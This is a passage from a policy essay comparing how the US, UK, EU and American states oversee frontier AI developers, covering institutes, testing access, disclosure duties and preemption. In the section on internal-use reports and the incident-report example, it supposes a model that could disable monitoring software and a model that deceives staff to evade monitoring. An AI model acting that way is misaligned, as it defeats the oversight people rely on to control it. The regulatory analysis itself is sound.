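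The remaining criticism concerns American models. CAISI publishes scores and detailed faults for named Chinese models, which it can download without permission. It publishes far less about faults in unreleased American models, so the public knows much more about Z.ai's safeguards than about what CAISI has found at American companies.

### Who runs the institute now?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report. Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration.

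Concern about a director testing his former employer's products is reasonable, but an agency can usually address it by keeping him out of decisions about that company. A ban on such appointments would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because they learned it at the companies that build them. The reported objection was to a company that was out of favour, rather than to conflicts of interest in general.

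His successor, Chris Fall, came from MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July after three months. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, less than seven weeks after joining NIST. In November the institute still had no permanent director.

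In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" substituted for "AI".

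A change in who directs the institute may have larger effects than its change of name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, described an informal arrangement in which staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office.

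Critics told the agency that findings could be altered or muted to please the tech industry, but they did not cite a case where this had happened. Others argued that being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and money. Both could happen. An official who works next to the president's advisers can warn them quickly, but those advisers can also more easily ask for a gentler report.

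The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its public reports on models had stopped. Some of the institute's work has still come out. NIST lists a CAISSI paper on how to prepare for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and on 28 October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks made through a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Guidance and test questions are useful to other testers, but the public can't learn from them how a particular model performed.

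### Does a voluntary body work better?

The administration argues that developers will cooperate with a small technical body that deals with concrete dangers and has no power to punish them. There is good evidence for this. The number of companies with testing agreements has risen from two under Biden to five under Trump. For its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. Two of those are Anthropic models, so the arrangement was still working during the company's dispute with the government. OpenAI has even asked policymakers to increase the institute's funding.

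Companies may have signed more agreements out of fear as well as trust. Models had become much better at hacking by May 2026, and a company might reasonably want the government on its side before something went wrong. Companies may also cooperate because they know the institute can do so little to them, in which case their cooperation is weaker evidence of what would happen if the institute found something serious.

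Critics worry first about the institute's expertise. It has lost its founding director and two more directors since, and $10 million doesn't pay for many experts when AI companies can offer the best people several times a government salary. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies were also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that only a government tester can use classified knowledge, and a company cannot dismiss it as it could a contractor, but the tester still needs enough skilled people to do the work.

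They also worry that the arrangement may not last. CAISI has already renegotiated its first two agreements to match a new president's priorities, and a company that dislikes the next version doesn't have to sign. Congress has not passed a law establishing the institute, although some members have introduced bills to do so, so a commerce secretary could close it as easily as Lutnick renamed it. The companies that promised to share unreleased models would then have no institute to share them with.

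## How did Britain and the European Union respond to the same pressure?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, almost four months before the Americans renamed theirs. According to the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

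The change came three days after Vance spoke at the Paris summit, where Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, gave mainly domestic reasons. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and said AI could end a decade of slow growth, but only if Britain dealt with the risks. On this view, testing serves growth because people and firms adopt AI faster when they trust it. That day the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services and science. Ministers were now courting a company whose models their institute tested, which gave them a reason to dislike embarrassing findings.

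Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. This is mostly right, since the institute went on testing for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It also kept studying models that misbehave without being told to, which is neither a crime nor a conventional security problem. But the government had listed bias among the subjects of the institute's early tests in 2023, so the institute did drop a subject when it was renamed. That made little difference to companies with unreleased models, but mattered more to people who had hoped the institute would study discriminatory software.

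Unlike its American counterpart, the British institute has stayed well funded. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the government's page on the AI Security Institute. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the £66 million in annual funding the institute reports, but the yearly increase depends on how long the new money must last.

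### The bill that never came

The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers repeated the promise in a statement published by the UK Parliament before the institute changed its name. The law would build on the voluntary commitments companies had made in Seoul and strengthen the institute's role.

The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay aligned with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. A law for a handful of developers could have been short, but adding copyright made the bill much harder to pass because the issue set technology companies against musicians, writers and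 film-makers.

The original plan also drew criticism. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness complained that the bill would leave out systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

By May 2026 ministers had stopped presenting the bill as the centre of their policy. According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, listed three measures in the Commons: expertise at the institute, a private industry that checks AI products, and regulation "at the point of use". Under that last approach, a bank or hospital answers to its usual regulator for the AI it uses, but no regulator supervises the company that built the model.

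The incidents of that summer put this policy under strain. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September what had happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. He announced no bill on frontier models. He pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team to respond to incidents caused by AI agents, and to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and transport. He also said the government would consider whether its security guidance needed strengthening for autonomous systems.

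Narayan argued that existing security practice, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, Britain needs better compliance more than new rules for AI. But two of the world's leading developers and the government's own institute had all failed to follow that practice, which is at least as good a reason to make it compulsory as to leave it voluntary.

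### Powers by way of a cyber security law

Five weeks later the government went a little further. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he planned to amend the cyber security bill to cover loss of control over AI, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. More detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

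Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it does too little. He describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and says near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When MPs debated the bill in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover. Miller's company sells AI security, so he benefits from stricter rules, but he is right that a power to act after an incident differs from a duty to test before release. Even on Smith's reading, ministers could choose to inspect, but developers would not routinely have to hand over their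 evaluations.

Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitor their agents while they run.

### Access that another government can interrupt

Britain has also seen the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

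Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Either American officials had already reviewed Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

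The case for letting Americans examine a model first is reasonable. A model that can find flaws in American government systems is dangerous in any foreign hands, including friendly ones, until someone fixes those flaws. But a delay of even a few weeks can push a British test past the model's release, when its findings can no longer affect the launch.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the new arrangement would last. He replied, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", but was confident that the institute would get the latest models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models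 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

### What Parliament's committees want

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator to enforce it. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* argues that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. It adds that no regulator can test a system before release or stop its release.

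The committee wants duties that grow with the level of risk. Some high-risk systems would need prior approval, and the law would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the law would also restrict the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details of any ban left to public consultation.

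The main objection to a single regulator is that a body overseeing hospitals, lawyers and lenders at once may understand none of them well, as Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) point out in *AI & Human Rights*. Lord Harper (2026), a Conservative, would prefer existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties to support growth. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They told the committee they needed more money and closer cooperation. The privacy regulator did not think the problems in its own field were "insurmountable under the current legislation".

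These objections are strong against a regulator for every use of AI but much weaker against one for frontier developers, because there are few of those companies and no existing regulator knows them well. A Commons committee proposed something close to this in November. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the proposed regulator, which could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release. The AI Security Institute would stay separate and supply technical evidence. The separation might protect the institute's friendly relations with companies, but only partly, because companies would know its findings could reach the regulator.

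The government was due to answer the human rights committee by 14 November. The deadline passed without commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Since then, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and a letter from institute officials have made the subject more urgent for Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reported on 2 December that he would push for major safeguards before Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. Britain itself still had no frontier AI bill.

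### What a frontier developer owes the AI Office

The European Union already had an AI law when the pressure to deregulate began. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. These duties bind any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

The Act places its strictest duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the European rules but not SB 53. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but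 may argue that its model does not carry systemic risk.

Article 55 of the Act then requires the company to evaluate the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The article leaves most practical questions open. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company an agreed way to show that it complies with Article 55, which is mandatory.

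Under the code, a company first writes a safety framework, much like the ones companies promised in Seoul, but it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each model, it then assesses at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the results with limits it has set in advance. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company chooses its own limits, as in Seoul, but must now explain them to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

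The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model for risks such as loss of control.

The results go into a model report, which also describes how the model works, how people may use it, the evaluations, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

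The company can launch without the office's permission. It publishes only summaries of the report, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive material.

If something goes wrong, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

| Serious incident | First report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
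| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

As under California's law, the clock starts only when the company learns of its model's involvement.

### Who signed, and who refused?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole code by August 2025. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, saying that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

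Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He had a point about outside evaluation. The code makes outside testing the default, but Article 55 does not expressly require independent evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and that a company's evaluation of its own models no longer meets that standard.

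Meta is still bound by Article 55 even though it refused the code. A company outside the code has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has warned that such a company may receive more requests for information. xAI accepted the chapter about testing and disclosure but objected to the rest of the package.

### What did the simplification law change?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked the Commission to suspend the rules for two years, both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. The Commission first refused any pause, but in November it proposed a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it expected to save businesses money. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties on high-risk systems would have begun.

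The Act treats an AI system as high-risk when it is used for a sensitive purpose, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets a loan or controlling a medical device. Those who had to comply complained, with some justification, that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for sensitive uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

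None of this postponed the duties of frontier developers under Article 55. For example, a software firm that built a tool for sorting job applications on top of a frontier model gained 16 months to meet the rules for high-risk systems. The model's developer still owed the AI Office its risk assessment, model report and incident reports.

The Union therefore gave business about half of what it had asked for but kept the rules for the most capable models. These rules were easier to keep because they had already applied for nearly a year, most of the leading companies had agreed to a code, and no small business had to comply with them. Because of the delay, people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for protections against faulty systems, and the harms from those systems are less speculative than many of the risks in the code.

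### What can the AI Office do to a company?

For the first year after August 2025, the duties existed but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents and information from the provider of any general-purpose model. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also require access to the model, including its source code. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

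After that, the Commission can tell the company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a company for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the fictional Californian company described earlier, with revenue of $2 billion, the limit would be $60 million.

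Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the powers apply most fully to newer ones.

The Commission sent requests for information in late August 2026. This is the mildest of its powers, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law. But a company that ignores a formal demand, or answers it dishonestly, risks a fine. Companies have never risked a fine by declining to answer UK AISI's questions.

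### Access without power, and power without much practice

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | The EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Before a launch | Tests some models itself, by agreement | Should have the company's own report by the day of launch |
| If a company refuses access | Can do nothing | Can fine it, if the model is on the EU market |
| After a bad result | Tells the company and the government | Can require repairs, or restrict or withdraw the model |
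| What the public sees | Results the institute chooses to publish | At most, summaries by the company |

The British approach has produced more published evidence so far, such as UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office mainly receives documents that companies have written about themselves, and an official who has never tried to break a safeguard will find it hard to tell a thorough report from a superficial one. Aware of this problem, the office invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of outside technical help with evaluations. That is small compared with the British institute's yearly budget, though the office also has its own staff.

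Even powers like the EU's might not have got Britain access to Mythos 5.1. Mint reports that Anthropic offered the model only to a set of American organisations, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the European market. If a developer sells a model only in its home country, or keeps it for its own staff, the EU may have little more claim to see it than Britain does.

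The EU would have more power over a company that wanted European customers, because a developer that gave the AI Office a false account of its tests would risk its revenue there. The American government could still make enforcement difficult. If it forbade a company to share a model that EU law required the company to open to inspectors, the company would have to break American or EU rules, or leave the European market. Britain would face the same problem if it passed the law its committees want, and it would have a smaller market to bargain with.

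A regulator could combine the two approaches by relying on an institute's tests, but confidentiality is the obstacle. Companies show UK AISI prototypes of safeguards and other material because they trust it not to pass them to anyone who might fine them. The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator would face this problem from the start.

### The international network changes its name

The international network in which the British institute and the AI Office meet also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it changed from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name describes the work its members can most easily share, which is working out how to test a model and checking whether two laboratories get the same result.

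The focus on measurement also suits the group's varied members. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and the EU's representative is a regulator. They can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on what to do about the result. Common methods are useful to all of them, and a company would find it harder to dismiss a result that several countries had reproduced. But Britain's role as coordinator did not get it access to Mythos 5.1.

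## What must companies disclose under American state laws, and can Washington override them?

No federal law requires developers to hand over their safety tests, so the compulsory duties in the United States come from the states. Those duties took their present shape after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that they would also have needed a way to turn such models off.

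Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. But he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

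Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size and ignores how people use them, so his stated objection can't fully explain the veto. SB 53 does make some concessions to that objection. Starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller developers may need regulating later. A crude threshold also does less damage when a company that crosses it has to publish documents than when it faces liability for harm. Newsom had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute's work as a better-informed alternative, but by the time he signed SB 53, the institute had a new name and narrower tasks.

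### From liability to disclosure

SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty and the special liability for harm that were in SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the stricter version of the law California eventually got. A developer now violates SB 53 by failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, misleading people about catastrophic risk or departing from its own safety framework. SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, so an injured person can still sue under other applicable laws.

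New York also dropped a ban on release from its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing any model it determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, explained at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewritten act copies most of SB 53.

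The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires these documents but does not offer the protection from liability.

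| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; at each launch, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same, but the framework must describe practices "in detail" | Same, with machine-readable summaries, plus a redacted audit report |
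| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
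| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Same as New York |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

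The most important duty in SB 53 is that a company must follow its own safety framework. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write frameworks and keep to them, but nobody could take them to court if they didn't. Under SB 53, the California attorney general can. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because breaking a firm promise may cost a company $1 million, its lawyers will advise making fewer firm promises. The law requires the framework to address ten subjects, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, but lets the company choose the thresholds.

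The penalties are small for companies of this size. For the fictional Californian developer with $2 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty would be 0.05% of a year's sales, while the European Union could fine it up to $60 million. A company below the revenue threshold must still publish a few basic facts about each frontier model and report incidents, but in both California and New York the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

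State officials also have few ways to find out that a summary is false. SB 53 relies partly on employees to expose such problems. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections exclude contractors and most engineers, although California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. The rewritten New York act has no whistleblower section.

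### What does a state learn about models used only inside a company?

The reports on internal use are the most unusual part of these laws, because they cover models that a company may never release. SB 53 requires companies to send the state regular summaries. A company's published framework must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the business, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around human oversight.

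Suppose the fictional company lets a new model write and run training code in January, assesses the danger in February and sends its summary at the end of March. By then, the model has been in use for up to three months. In the summary, the company might say that the model could disable some of the monitoring software but that a catastrophe is very unlikely because engineers review important changes. An official could compare this with the published framework and ask questions, but SB 53 gives the official no power to demand the full assessment, inspect the logs or order the company to stop using the model.

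The official may also have trouble passing the information on. The text of SB 53 archived by AGORA expressly lets the state send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the state office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. This difference could matter a great deal, because the federal institute has people who know how to test a model, while California's Office of Emergency Services mainly plans for fires, floods and earthquakes.

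Even so, the summaries give a state information that neither system cards nor launch-day testing provides, along with a dated record of what the company said. If a model later escaped its controls, investigators could compare that record with what the company's staff knew. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is itself a violation unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

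### Who checks the company's account?

The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls Illinois's annual audit "a significant new obligation". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars either the auditor or the developer from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids the developer to tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

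This audit checks whether the company did what its framework and the disclosure rules required, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it carefully. An auditor would still catch a company that promised to test for biological risks before every launch and then skipped a test, which outsiders could easily miss. Officials see less than the auditor because the act entitles them to a report with the company's redactions.

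Two California laws set standards for outside assessors of AI systems but do not require developers to hire one. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will recognise independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

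The two states' laws complement each other, perhaps unintentionally. California must certify its first verifiers by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could look for one that California has certified. But independent testers are scarce. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model from the same family as the attackers, which OpenAI supplied free. A rule against financial interests might not cover an auditor that depends on the audited company for such access.

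### Which companies supported which laws?

*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which cautioned that some groups might not yet have responded to the latest changes.

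Industry pressure and opposing demands from sponsors for stronger rules shaped the final text of New York's act, Andrews reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After Hochul cut the act back, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it while asking for a federal law.

Companies became more supportive as the laws required less. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory and extended it to competitors that hadn't adopted it. Their support is therefore better evidence that the laws are workable than that they are demanding.

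### The attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The first serious attempt to do this for AI came in 2025, when the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the plan had an obvious weakness, since it would have suspended the states' rules without putting any federal rules in their place.

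President Trump then tried an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that there would not be "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to bring lawsuits and directed officials to attach conditions to some federal funding, including broadband money, so that states with laws the administration disliked might lose it.

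None of this cancelled a state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal employees. The Constitution places itself, treaties, and laws made by Congress above state law. An order can displace a state's rules only where Congress has given the president or an agency the power to do so, and no existing statute clearly does so for the safety of frontier models. A company that violated SB 53 would still owe California the penalty, even if it cited the order.

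The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or a federal law. It could argue that the states are interfering with interstate trade, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. That argument is difficult to make when a law treats local and outside companies alike, as SB 53 does, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. A free speech argument may be more promising, because these laws make companies publish their views on how dangerous their products are. The state would reply that states often require factual warnings and reports. Courts have not settled how far states can go in requiring them for AI.

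The funding conditions face a similar limit, since Congress decides how to spend federal money and agencies can add only conditions that a statute allows. A state can also decline the money, but in a poor state that needs broadband, the threat of losing it might be enough to stop a bill even without a court ruling.

The best-known case so far is xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department intervened in the suit, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A victory there would encourage challenges elsewhere, but a ruling about discrimination would not decide whether a state may ask for a summary of a safety test. Trump's order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois, which passed its own law the following summer. It may have deterred legislators in other states, but there is no way to count the bills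 they never introduced.

### Are fifty sets of rules unworkable?

The argument behind the order is reasonable. A company can't sensibly train one version of a model for Ohio and another for Texas. If fifty legislatures each set their own tests, definitions and deadlines, a developer would spend its time reconciling them, and the strictest state would in effect set the rules for the whole country.

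The three frontier laws don't yet support this. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four types of critical incident, often word for word. The frameworks they require must cover the same ten subjects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, instead describes the Illinois act as an addition to "an emerging patchwork".

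Suppose the fictional company learns at nine on a Monday morning in 2027 that its model, outside any test, has deceived staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require a report by nine on Thursday, while California allows 15 days. All three laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description, so the company can write one report by Thursday and send it to all three states. It can handle most of the other differences the same way. A company that follows the strictest version of each rule will satisfy all three laws, and none of them forbids what another requires.

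Skadden's word is more apt for what may come next. The New York office has power to write new rules and may consider requiring more information, such as further details after an incident. Officials in New York and Illinois could read "reasonable belief" in different ways. And these laws agree because legislators in Albany and Springfield chose to copy Sacramento, which those in the other 47 states needn't do. The complaint also has more force outside frontier safety. State laws on discrimination, training data and the labelling of AI content cover different subjects, and some of them reach companies much smaller than OpenAI. (What compliance costs these companies is a separate question.)

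The states apply the argument for uniformity to their own cities. California's law overrides local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### What would a federal law put in their place?

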